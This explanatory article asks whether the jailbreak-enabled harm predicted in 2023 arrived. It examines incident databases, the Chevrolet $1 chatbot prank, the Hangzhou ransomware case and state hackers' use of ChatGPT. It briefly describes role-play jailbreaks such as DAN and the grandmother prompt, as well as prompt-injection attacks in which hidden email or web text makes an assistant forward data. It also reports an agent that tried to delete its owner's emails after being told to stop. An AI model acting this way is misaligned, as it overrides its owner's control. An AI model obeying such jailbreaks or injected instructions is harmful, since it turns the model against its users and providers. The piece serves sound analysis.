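# Did the wave of harm from jailbroken AI predicted in 2023 arrive?

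## What was feared in 2023, and what would count as it coming true

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI chatbot to do something its safety training or filters should make it refuse. Users started writing jailbreaks almost as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. During 2023, security practitioners, heads of AI laboratories and the press warned that jailbreaks would lead to serious harm, and some gave dates that have since passed. The warnings ranged from pranks on company chatbots to help with biological weapons, so whether the harm arrived depends a good deal on what one counts.

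### How a chatbot refuses, and how users get round it

The model behind a chatbot writes by predicting a likely next word from the text so far, adding it, and repeating. This procedure doesn't distinguish a bomb recipe from a cake recipe, so developers have to train the model to refuse afterwards. In a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they preferred more likely. If the raters reliably prefer a polite refusal over bomb instructions, the trained model will mostly refuse. Providers then add filters, which are separate programs that check what the user typed or what the model wrote and block anything in a banned category. They also monitor use, and they warn, suspend or ban people who keep breaking the rules. Together, refusal training, filters, monitoring and bans are called safeguards.

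Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* that ChatGPT would not explain how to pick a lock, because doing so "is illegal and can be used for unlawful purposes". When a user first told it to play an evil confidant and then asked again, it explained how to use a tension wrench and rake picks. The most famous role-play prompts, called DAN for "Do Anything Now", were long texts that told the chatbot to play a second AI free of the rules. Another prompt had it play a grandmother whose bedtime story explained how to make a bomb. Role-play worked because developers had trained the models both to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests, and a dangerous request presented as part of a story looked more like an instruction to follow.

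In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and elsewhere between December 2022 and December 2023, and found 1,405 jailbreaks among them. Most of the 803 accounts behind these jailbreaks posted only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The researchers then tried the jailbreaks on six models, with questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy forbids. Five prompts succeeded 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. The researchers also tested three added filters, none of which cut the success rate by more than nine percentage points. OpenAI did respond, and about 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time against the version of ChatGPT it released on 6 November 2023. But when the researchers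 changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the prompts' success rate went from 48% back up to 86%.

These figures count a jailbreak as a success if the model answered a forbidden question, whether or not anyone was harmed. Across the six models, jailbreaks succeeded most often at getting political lobbying material, followed by legal opinions and then pornography. A chatbot that offers a legal opinion breaks its provider's policy but usually harms nobody.

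### Prompt injection has a different victim

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, where someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against the user. The programmer Simon Willison, in his blog series *Prompt injection* (2025), explains this with an imaginary assistant that can read and send its owner's email. An attacker sends the owner an email telling the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. When the owner asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads that email and forwards the figures. A filter for dangerous content would not catch this, because forwarding email is part of the assistant's job and the only problem is who gave the instruction.

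The attack is possible because the model receives the owner's request and the attacker's message as one run of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, describes a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between" instructions and data. Researchers demonstrated working attacks early, including one in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) that hid a first set of instructions in the middle of a Wikipedia article and a second set in text that a particular search query would retrieve.

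People have never used "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" consistently. Willison, who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, complained in March 2024 that others kept saying it when they meant jailbreaking. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two standard catalogues of AI attacks, OWASP's and MITRE's, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. So a headline about a "prompt injection attack" may describe either a user misusing a chatbot or a stranger stealing from that user.

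### The mood of 2023

In the spring of 2023 jailbreaking was mostly a hobby. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student, ran a website called Jailbreak Chat where visitors voted prompts up or down, and he told Metz that getting a forbidden answer felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. A Reddit forum on jailbreaking gained 12,800 members in six months. Companies were also hurrying to connect chatbots to other software. In late March OpenAI let outside developers build ChatGPT into products that browse the web, and startups were soon offering assistants that booked flights and filled in calendars. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, told MIT Technology Review that he expected "pretty much a disaster from a security and privacy perspective" (*Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster*). *White House is working with hackers to 'jailbreak' ChatGPT's safeguards*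 (O'Brien, 2023) reported in May that the White House was backing a plan for thousands of hackers to try to break the leading companies' models at that summer's DEF CON convention in Las Vegas. Jenna Burrell, of the research group Data & Society, saw mainly "playful hacker behavior" at the time, though she thought less playful uses could follow.

### Three predictions in one

The warnings of that year mixed together three claims that need quite different evidence.

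One claim was that people could defeat the safeguards. By the spring of 2023 a student with a browser could already show this in an afternoon. In July researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere showed that a program could write jailbreaks automatically. The claim has held up since. Willison describes an October 2025 paper in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They got through most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

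Another claim was that models would become capable of giving attackers serious help once they complied. Some of the jailbreaks of 2023 produced instructions for a Molotov cocktail, which are easy to find without a chatbot. The measure that matters is therefore uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the other means available. In July 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told US senators that AI might help people make biological weapons within two to three years. This was a forecast about capability, so it could come true even if nobody attempted an attack.

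The boldest claim was that harm would happen by a certain date. For example, respondents to a survey by the security company BlackBerry expected a cyberattack "credited to ChatGPT" within a year. For such a prediction to come true, someone has to want to do damage, find a chatbot more convenient than the usual tools, escape the provider's monitoring and succeed against a victim, and someone else has to find out and publish it.

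Harm from jailbreaks by a given date can't be more likely than any one of the conditions it depends on. Suppose that in mid-2023 someone was 99% sure that safeguards would keep failing, saw a 50% chance that models would be useful enough to matter by the end of 2024, and thought that, if both held, there was a 40% chance of somebody doing real damage with a jailbroken model in that time. Multiplying the three gives just under 20%. If a new jailbreak then made this person certain that safeguards would keep failing, the result would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. But new jailbreaks were the evidence reporters had available each week, and it was easy to take each one as a sign that the damage was getting closer.

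Other warnings had no date. Tramèr's team had shown that it could plant false material in the data developers use to train models. The team found no sign that anyone had done this in a real attack, but Tramèr told MIT Technology Review that it was only a matter of time. He may well be right, but the absence of attacks by any given date would not prove him wrong.

### Four conditions for jailbreak-enabled harm

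A jailbreak has enabled harm when all four of these hold:

1. There is a real victim or a real loss.
2. The model had safeguards.
3. The attacker defeated them.
4. The model's help made a difference.

Only cases with a victim count, which excludes researchers' demonstrations and what Willison calls "screenshot attacks", in which someone gets a chatbot to write something embarrassing and posts a screenshot.

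The requirement that a model have safeguards matters because some models barely have any. Shen and colleagues found that Dolly, an early open-source model, answered forbidden questions about 86% of the time without any jailbreak. A criminal could do a lot of damage with a model like that, but it wouldn't count as harm from a jailbreak.

Defeating the safeguards means getting the model to do something they are meant to prevent. A request too ordinary for any safeguard to block doesn't count. Most prompt injections don't count either, at least under a narrow definition, because the hijacked assistant does something its owner could have asked for openly.

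The last condition, uplift, is the hardest to check because nobody can rerun the crime without the chatbot. Someone who gets lockpicking instructions from a jailbroken chatbot and then burgles a house has met the first three conditions, but a library book would have worked as well. In March 2024 Willison wrote that he didn't think he had heard of any real case in which a jailbroken model helped a user commit a crime they couldn't have committed otherwise. He pointed out that motivated criminals have plenty of other sources.

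### A car for a dollar

In December 2023 a California car dealership, Chevrolet of Watsonville, had a ChatGPT-based chatbot on its website. Chris White, a software engineer who was looking at cars there, asked it to write some code, and it did. His screenshots spread, and other people tried the chatbot too. One of them, Chris Bakke, told it to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer with "no takesies backsies". He then offered $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, and the bot accepted. VentureBeat's *A Chevy for $1* gives the Tahoe's starting list price as $58,195.

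No car was sold, and the offer was not legally binding, as Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) noted. Fullpath, the company that supplied the bot, took it off the dealer's site. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (2023), Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, counted 3,000 attempts to make the bot say silly things and said 99% of them failed, which would still mean about 30 worked. Horwitz was defending his company's product, but Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the bot often refused.

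The case fails the first condition, unless a day or two of embarrassment and the removal of the chat window count as a loss. It partly meets the condition on safeguards. Users got past Fullpath's instruction that the bot discuss only cars, but they didn't have to get past OpenAI's safety training, because chatbots aren't trained to refuse to agree to a price. The model's help can't have made a difference, because no theft took place.

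Even so, people have kept retelling the prank. The AI Incident Database's page *Chevrolet of Watsonville* lists it as Incident 622 and names the dealership among the harmed, while Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* presumed that no dealer was harmed. The security company Bugcrowd, which sells testing against jailbreaks, describes it as a jailbreak in which Bakke got the bot to sell him a $76,000 car, and warns that such attacks can force "a legally binding $1 car sale".

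### An email that any model would write

In an invented case, a thief asks a chatbot for a short, friendly note from a payroll department, asking staff to confirm their bank details through a link before Friday. Payroll departments send notes like this all the time, so the chatbot writes it. The thief adds a link to a fake login page and sends the note to 400 people. One of them types in her password, and her salary for the next month goes to the thief's account.

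In this case a real victim suffered a real loss, and the model had safeguards. But the thief didn't have to defeat them, because the request looked innocent. A thief who writes good English didn't need the chatbot, since he could have copied a genuine payroll email in five minutes. But it saved time or money for a thief who doesn't know the language or who wanted a separate version for each of the 400 recipients.

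### A strict reading and a loose one

Neither case counts on a strict reading, which requires all four conditions. By that standard, there is very little jailbreak-enabled harm on record for 2023 and 2024. A loose reading counts any misuse of an AI system that gave someone else reason to complain. Both cases qualify under that definition, and the wave had begun by Christmas 2023.

Both readings are biased. The loose one makes it too easy to conclude that the wave arrived, since almost any fraud now involves some software with AI in it, and a joke about a Chevrolet gets the same weight as a stolen salary. The strict one is biased the other way, because most of the evidence it requires is hidden. The woman who lost her salary saw an email, but neither she, her bank nor the police saw the prompt that produced it. Usually only the thief and the provider could know whether a safeguard failed,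 and the provider would have to go looking. A shortage of proven cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, especially for the years when providers published little about misuse.

It is sensible to judge each forecast first by its own wording and then by the four conditions, because the two tests can give different results. For instance, a cyberattack can be "credited to ChatGPT" without any jailbreak. If news reports had attributed the thief's payroll email to ChatGPT, BlackBerry's respondents could have claimed to be right even if no safeguard had failed.

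## What incident databases count, and what they miss

Nobody keeps a complete record of harm from AI. The EU and California require some companies to report serious incidents, but the authorities who receive these reports don't have to publish them (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). Anyone checking the predictions of 2023 has to rely on databases compiled from news stories and company announcements.

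### 289 cyberattacks

The most relevant database is *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that the security writer Daniel Miessler announced in November 2026. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), he explains that he wanted to know how much attackers really use AI. Each entry is one operation that a model provider, a security company, a government or the press has publicly described, and in which someone states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. On 17 November 2026, the site had 289 entries, the earliest from 2023.

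Miessler grades the evidence that attackers used AI. He calls 146 entries "confirmed" because the provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says AI was used and has evidence such as the provider's own logs or the attacker's prompts. Another 110 are "strong" because a credible security company infers AI use from traces, such as comments in malicious code that look like a language model's work. The other 33 are "suspected" because the evidence is thin, sometimes only the attacker's own boast. The grade doesn't reflect how much damage the attack did. For example, someone tried to fool the password company LastPass in 2024 with a fake of its chief executive's voice, and the entry is "confirmed" even though its title calls the attack an attempt.

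| Year | Entries | AI did attack work itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The third column covers 25 attacks that an AI ran on its own and 67 that it ran partly on its own. In the other 197, a person ran the attack and used AI for tasks such as writing a phishing email.

All five of the database's entries for 2023 are voice or face fakes. They are a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a video call with a swapped face in the Chinese city of Baotou, another fake video call in the Indian state of Kerala, a set of loan applications in Hong Kong, and a phone call with a cloned voice to the software company Retool. Only the Hong Kong case has the top grade. None of the five is a case of a jailbroken chatbot, though people were warning about jailbreaks that year.

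Most of the entries also depend on one account. Of the 289, 201 have a single publisher, 57 (20%) have two or more independent publishers, and Miessler knows of the other 31 only through other incident databases. Often only the company that investigated an attack has the data, and many of these companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. A single account isn't necessarily wrong, but readers can't check it against an independent one.

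Miessler records which model the attackers used, if anyone has said, and what it did for them. He doesn't list defeated safeguards among the things he records. No source names the model for 170 of the entries, which makes it hard to establish that there were safeguards to defeat. He says he has certainly missed some attacks and got others wrong. The total is still changing, and his announcement, dated 18 November, gives 286 entries, three fewer than the site.

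### Databases of every kind of AI harm

The AI Incident Database lists the Chevrolet prank along with incidents as varied as robotaxi crashes and invented legal citations. Volunteers send in news stories, and editors group stories about the same event under one incident number. An incident can be an alleged harm or a near miss. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The database's *Information security* page shows that the numbering had reached at least 1846 by late November 2026.

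In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), an editor of the database, grouped the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 by theme. The largest group was scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents. Eleven incidents concerned AI agents and cybersecurity, but only some of those were attacks. One was a ransomware operation driven by a language model, while in another, an agent tried to delete its owner's emails after she had told it to stop.

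Atherton warns against reading such groups as measures of how often something happens. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Fake videos around its election had made him curious, so he searched the local press for older cases.

Researchers at MIT use a language model to classify the same incidents by type and severity. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents with malicious actors, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Malicious actors are still the largest category on the tracker's current page, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) wrote for Time that reports of malicious use had risen eightfold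 since 2022, the most of any category. Atherton told him that the overall rise in incidents partly reflected closer media scrutiny.

The tracker's severity ratings deserve less trust than its categories. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents to set a standard for the language models. The experts' agreement about severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so a language model can match that standard and still be a poor guide to whether incidents are getting worse.

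The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has automated nearly all the work of compiling its incident database. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the stories come from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort events involving AI into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could, and discard the rest. The OECD says that it probably has only a subset of what happens and that it doesn't independently verify the stories.

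In the spring of 2026 Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. By early December the monitor had about 19,565 incidents and hazards combined. One of the hazards from 2 December is Elon Musk warning that AI could lead to human extinction, and another is a Swiss regulator warning about AI-driven cyberattacks. They appear in the same list as a breach of Canadian government networks that compromised 125,000 documents. Anyone who used the combined total to test whether the warnings had come true would be counting some of the warnings as evidence.

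Incident databases also differ in what they count as one entry. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) is a single entry for Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it had banned, whereas Miessler has five entries for five hacking groups that used ChatGPT in February 2024. The OECD's software may also record one event as two if an article appears more than four days after the first. Mengesha and colleagues ran into the same problem when they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations.

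The OECD says that AI incidents and hazards have increased in number but fallen as a share of all AI news. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also uses shares to track 14 themes, including cyberattacks. Such a share can fall while the number of attacks rises, because newspapers are writing more about AI in general.

None of the three databases has a standard field for whether someone defeated a model's safeguards. The AI Incident Database records the developer, the deployer and whoever was harmed. MIT adds the cause, the type of risk, the severity and the EU's legal risk level, and the OECD has similar labels along with the country and industry. So no search of these databases will produce a count of jailbreak-enabled harm. Counting it requires reading the reports behind each case, which often don't mention how the attacker got the model to help.

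### Early misuse took little skill

One early study, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), did look at method. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They found the reports using software that monitors millions of websites and social media accounts, and a keyword search. Two of them independently labelled the tactics in each report, then settled their disagreements.

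In the study, nearly nine in ten cases involved people using a model's ordinary abilities to do harm, rather than attacking the model itself, for example with a jailbreak. Most of the misuse took minimal technical skill. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person. In one case, a finance worker sent scammers $25 million after a video call in which they used AI to imitate several of his colleagues. The most frequent goal was influencing public opinion, at 27%, while cyberattacks made up about 1%.

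Researchers had carried out all of the jailbreaks and prompt injections in the sample as tests or demonstrations. Marchal and colleagues found only two cases outside research in which anyone had compromised a model, and neither involved a user persuading a chatbot to do something it would otherwise refuse. One was a tool that lets artists alter their pictures to spoil any model trained on them. The other was FreedomGPT, a chatbot that its makers offered without the usual restrictions.

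The study is good evidence of what the press reported in the first 15 months after the warnings began, but weaker evidence of what people were doing. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks may have happened without publicity and that companies may keep attacks private. If a propagandist used a jailbreak to produce a fake news article and reporters saw only the article, the study would have counted it as ordinary falsification. The study is also old, and it ends before any of the attacks in which Miessler found AI doing the work itself.

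### How a count can triple when nothing has changed

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an attack has to pass before it reaches a database, starting with somebody noticing the harm and recognising that AI was involved. Each filter removes some of the attacks that passed the previous one, so the share that reaches the database is the product of the shares that pass each filter.

Suppose criminals use AI in 1,000 attacks in a year. People discover that AI was involved in 100 of them and publish accounts of 30. The editor of a database finds half of those accounts, so the database lists 15 attacks.

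The next year there are again 1,000 attacks, just as harmful as before. But investigators have got better at recognising AI and now do so in 15% of cases. Companies and newspapers publish 40% of the recognised cases, and the editor finds 80% of what they publish, so the database shows 48 attacks. The count has more than tripled, although no single step improved by more than 60%. Miessler's count also roughly tripled, from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025.

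Real filters are just as uneven. Victims, like the woman who lost her salary, rarely learn that AI was involved. Verizon's 2025 data breach report cited the AI platforms as the source of its evidence that attackers were using generative AI, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*.

Each provider sees only its own models. If 600 of the 1,000 attackers had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, no provider would have logs of what they did. If the other 400 had used a model from one company that monitors use closely and publishes what it finds, that model would appear to be the one attackers used most. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and attacks involving AI agents, warns that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible and that effective controls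 seldom get reported.

Databases built on media coverage overrepresent incidents involving large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents. More attention to AI also leads to more reports. But attention can fade as AI becomes routine, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that growing underreporting is probably by far the larger effect in the AI Incident Database. If so, the database's counts understate how fast harm has grown.

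The count also depends on how much effort the editors put in. Atherton and his colleagues added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July 2026, a rise of 37% in half a year. Some of the increase comes from Kosovo.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are safer to use than totals as long as the biases stay the same, but the biases in these databases have clearly changed. The researchers would also adjust for how many people use AI, since twice as many users will produce twice the harm if nothing else changes. That adjustment is right for judging whether AI has become more dangerous per use, but it matters less here because the people who predicted a wave meant total harm, including any increase caused by wider use.

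### Which conclusions survive

Miessler's count for 2026 is already 6.6 times the 2024 count, but the true number of attacks could have grown by much less or much more.

The evidence that AI's role in attacks has changed is stronger. If AI had already been carrying out 45% of attacks in 2024, the chance that a random sample of 27 would include none of them is less than one in a million. The entries aren't a random sample, but an attack run by an AI would have been even bigger news in 2024 than in 2026, so press attention should have made such cases easier to find in 2024. Part of the change may come from investigators learning what to look for, or from companies becoming keener to call an attack autonomous, but it is hard to believe that this explains all of it.

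Scams and fakes may not outnumber other kinds of misuse by as much as the figures suggest. MIT's tracker and Marchal's study both put fakes near the top, but both rely mainly on press reports, which MIT's tracker gets through the AI Incident Database. Fakes are also easier to recognise. Someone who has a video call with a faked colleague will usually find out eventually, but someone who reads an email written by a chatbot may never know.

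If a spectacular crime in 2023 had depended on a jailbroken chatbot, it would probably be on record, because reporters were already writing about jailbreaks every week and would have been eager to cover it. But thousands of small frauds like the payroll email could have happened that year without appearing in any of these databases.

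## A cyberattack "credited to ChatGPT" within a year

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, the polling company OnePoll surveyed 1,500 IT decision-makers in North America, the UK and Australia. BlackBerry's press release on the results, *ChatGPT May Already Be Used in Nation State Cyberattacks* (2023), reported that 51% predicted a successful cyberattack "credited to ChatGPT" in less than a year. Shishir Singh, the chief technology officer of BlackBerry's cybersecurity business, reported in BlackBerry's *IT Leaders Predict ChatGPT-Enabled Cyberattacks Are Imminent* that 78% expected such an attack within two years. The deadlines fell in January 2024 and January 2025.

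### What BlackBerry was selling

BlackBerry, which paid for the survey, sold "AI-driven" security software and recommended it at the end of the press release. Singh argued that companies should replace older "signature-based" software, which recognises malicious programs by comparing them with known ones. BlackBerry had a commercial reason to publicise alarming answers, though this does not make the respondents wrong. In the press release, 82% of respondents "plan to invest" in AI-driven security within two years, but in Singh's post the same 82% "would consider investing".

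Respondents worried most about a modest use of ChatGPT. Just over half (53%) feared it would help hackers write more believable phishing emails, which trick people into opening an attachment or giving up a password. Slightly fewer (48%) feared it would help create new malware.

Journalists made the prediction stronger. Infosecurity Magazine's *IT Leaders Reveal Cyber Fears Around ChatGPT* said most security leaders expected ChatGPT "to be at the heart of" a successful attack. The summary at the top of an article by GCN, a news site for state and local government, used the phrase "behind a successful hack", although the article itself kept the word "credited". If a gang told the police that ChatGPT had helped tidy up its code, the gang would be crediting ChatGPT with a part in the attack, but ChatGPT would hardly have been at the heart of it.

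### Ransomware in Hangzhou

An attack much like the one predicted happened before the end of 2023. On 20 November, a company in the Chinese city of Hangzhou told police that ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, had made its servers unusable. The attackers demanded 20,000 Tether, a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar. Police analysed the malware and the payment addresses, and had arrested four people by 1 December. The South China Morning Post, citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported that the four admitted "optimising the program with the help of ChatGPT". The newspaper called it the first such case in China, where ChatGPT is not officially available. Pandaily's *Hangzhou Cracks Major Ransomware Case* dates the police's announcement to 28 December, about a month before the first deadline.

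The company was a real victim and ChatGPT had safeguards, but none of the reports mentions a jailbreak. The gang may not have needed one. Making a program encrypt files faster, for example, is an ordinary programming task that a chatbot has no obvious reason to refuse.

It is also doubtful that ChatGPT made much difference. According to Global Times' *Criminal suspects using ChatGPT to blackmail arrested in E China's Hangzhou* (2023), all four suspects had qualifications in network security and had worked for large internet companies, so they could probably have improved their code without it. The evidence that they used ChatGPT at all is a confession in police custody, reported by state media.

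*AI Hacking Incidents* doesn't list the Hangzhou case, so anyone who had judged BlackBerry's prediction from that database alone would have missed it.

### Five state-linked groups

The companies published their first detailed evidence a few weeks after the January 2024 deadline. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) announced that the two companies had closed the accounts of five hacking groups linked to governments. Microsoft had been watching the groups' infrastructure and passed its findings to OpenAI.

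Forest Blizzard, part of Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar and wanted help with basic scripts. Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked for experts on the country's weapons programme and drafted text probably meant for phishing emails. Iran's Crimson Sandstorm wanted code that would evade detection and had a model write phishing emails, one of which tried to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. Of the two Chinese groups, Charcoal Typhoon wrote scripts and translated messages, while Salmon Typhoon translated technical papers and looked up information about intelligence agencies.

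In the one clear test of the safeguards that Microsoft described, the model refused Salmon Typhoon's request for code that looked malicious. Neither company reported a jailbreak. The phishing emails may not have required one, since a message that appears to come from a development agency looks as innocent as the payroll email.

Neither company named a victim. Microsoft said it had "not identified significant attacks employing the LLMs we monitor closely", which doesn't rule out smaller ones. Some of the phishing emails may well have reached people. OpenAI concluded that its models gave the groups "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public tools already offered. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though earlier tests of GPT-4 with outside security experts had supported it.

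In January 2023, 71% of the survey's respondents also thought that foreign states were probably already using ChatGPT for malicious purposes. Microsoft observed Salmon Typhoon using language models "throughout 2023", so this majority was either right or only slightly early. However, the survey question was about use, not successful attacks.

### Passwords, spyware and a failed attack on OpenAI

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) described a sample of the more than 20 operations the company had disrupted since January. The sample included three hacking groups.

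One of them, CyberAv3ngers, has links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had already compromised industrial controllers at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, and disrupted the water supply in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days that December. Both attacks fell within BlackBerry's first year, but OpenAI didn't connect ChatGPT to either. It did find the group asking ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial routers and for scripts to find vulnerable equipment. OpenAI pointed out that attackers used to get much of this from a search engine.

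SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, emailed OpenAI employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed support. Attached was a file called "some problems.zip" that would have given the attackers control of the recipient's computer, but OpenAI's security systems stopped the emails. During the same period, the group asked ChatGPT which topics would interest government employees and what to name an attachment so that filters wouldn't block it.

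The Iranian group STORM-0817 used ChatGPT to debug Android spyware that could copy a phone's contacts, call logs and location. The spyware was fairly crude and still in development. ChatGPT also helped the group with a tool for collecting details of an Instagram user's followers, and the group seems to have tested it on an Iranian journalist who had criticised the government. Of all the people in the three cases, this journalist comes closest to being an identifiable victim of something ChatGPT helped to make.

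OpenAI doesn't describe a jailbreak in any of these cases. It lists what the accounts asked for, including ways to disguise malicious code, but mostly leaves out ChatGPT's answers, so readers can't tell how often it refused. OpenAI judges that all three groups gained little they couldn't have found elsewhere.

OpenAI discovered all three groups through tip-offs, so a group that nobody had reported might have carried on unnoticed.

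### Malware with too many comments

Other evidence came from the comments in the malware, the notes programmers write to explain their code. Criminals seldom write them because they want to hide what the code is for, but language models comment on almost everything.

In March 2024 a criminal group known as TA547 sent fake invoices to dozens of German organisations. The attachment started a script that loaded Rhadamanthys, a program that steals information. Proofpoint, a security company, reported in its *Security Brief* that the script had a grammatically correct and very specific comment above each component. The company suspected that a language model had written or rewritten the script, but couldn't tell which model, or whether the group had copied the script from someone else. If a model was involved, it didn't make the malware more effective or harder to detect.

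A few months later HP (2024), which sells protection against such attacks, found a similar campaign against French speakers. Comments explained each line of the scripts, and even the function names were in French. The scripts installed AsyncRAT, a freely available spying program. HP's researcher Patrick Schläpfer considered the find significant because evidence of attackers using AI this way "has been scarce". HP's software had isolated the email attachment, according to heise online's *Cybercrime*, so that copy presumably hurt nobody.

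FunkSec achieved the most with AI. In December 2024 this new ransomware group claimed more than 85 victims, more than any other group that month. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) found that the group's code had comments in perfect English, although its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. The ransomware's developer was apparently a beginner. The program called its file-encryption function five times, where typical ransomware calls it once, and contained the password "RansomwarePassword123". Even so, the group released new versions days apart, and only three antivirus engines recognised one of them when it first appeared. If AI helped a beginner get that far, it gave the group more help than the Hangzhou gang can have needed.

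But some of the data FunkSec published came from older leaks, so nobody knows how many of the 85 victims were real. There is also no sign of a jailbreak. The group built its own chatbot on Miniapps, a platform that often lacks the restrictions of systems like ChatGPT. Check Point didn't establish that ChatGPT wrote any of the code.

### The prediction has two answers

On the strict reading, which requires all four conditions for jailbreak-enabled harm, no publicly documented case had fulfilled the prediction by January 2024 or January 2025.

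Google saw a similar pattern with its own chatbot, Gemini. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), which Google published just as the second deadline arrived, described attackers' jailbreak attempts as basic and based on publicly available prompts. SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) reported that state-backed hackers mainly used Gemini for common tasks such as research.

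On a loose reading, the prediction requires only a successful attack in which the authorities said ChatGPT played some part. The Hangzhou case qualifies, so the prediction had come true by the end of December 2023, in time for both deadlines.

BlackBerry didn't say who would have to credit the attack to ChatGPT, or how much ChatGPT would have to contribute. The loose reading is closer to the survey's wording, but someone who had read that ChatGPT would be "at the heart of" an attack would have expected something closer to the strict reading.

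### Scoring the forecast

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

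If the survey's percentages were probabilities, they would score as follows:

| Deadline | Forecast | Strict reading (no such attack) | Loose reading (Hangzhou counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 0.51 | 0.51² = 0.26 | 0.49² = 0.24 |
| January 2025 | 0.78 | 0.78² = 0.61 | 0.22² = 0.05 |
| Average | | 0.43 | 0.14 |

The one-year forecast was so close to 50% that it scores about the same whatever happened, so nearly all the difference in score comes from the two-year forecast. The respondents did much worse than a 50% forecast would have on the strict reading, and better on the loose one.

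The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes an event has probability *q* but announces *p*, the score they should expect is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). They control only the first term, which is zero only when they announce what they believe. A security executive who privately thought an attack was 51% likely would expect to score 0.25 by saying so and 0.40 by announcing 90%. BlackBerry and its survey respondents didn't have this incentive, because nobody was going to score them.

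The exercise is only illustrative, because a share of respondents is not a probability. The 51% figure measures how many people lean towards expecting an attack, but not how strongly, so the same result could come from very different beliefs. If the 51% each thought an attack was 55% likely and the others put it at 5%, the average probability would be about 30%. If the 51% put it at 95% and the others at 45%, the average would be about 70%.

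We would learn little about anyone's judgement from two forecasts about the same kind of event, even if they included real probabilities. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen, and measuring it requires many forecasts on different questions.

### More cautious voices

Some specialists at the time distinguished between claims that the survey combined. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, gave Infosecurity Magazine an assessment that described the next two years well. He said ChatGPT's guardrails were "easily defeated". But he also thought that criminals already wrote better phishing emails than ChatGPT did, and that it could write malware, "but not good malware, at least not yet".

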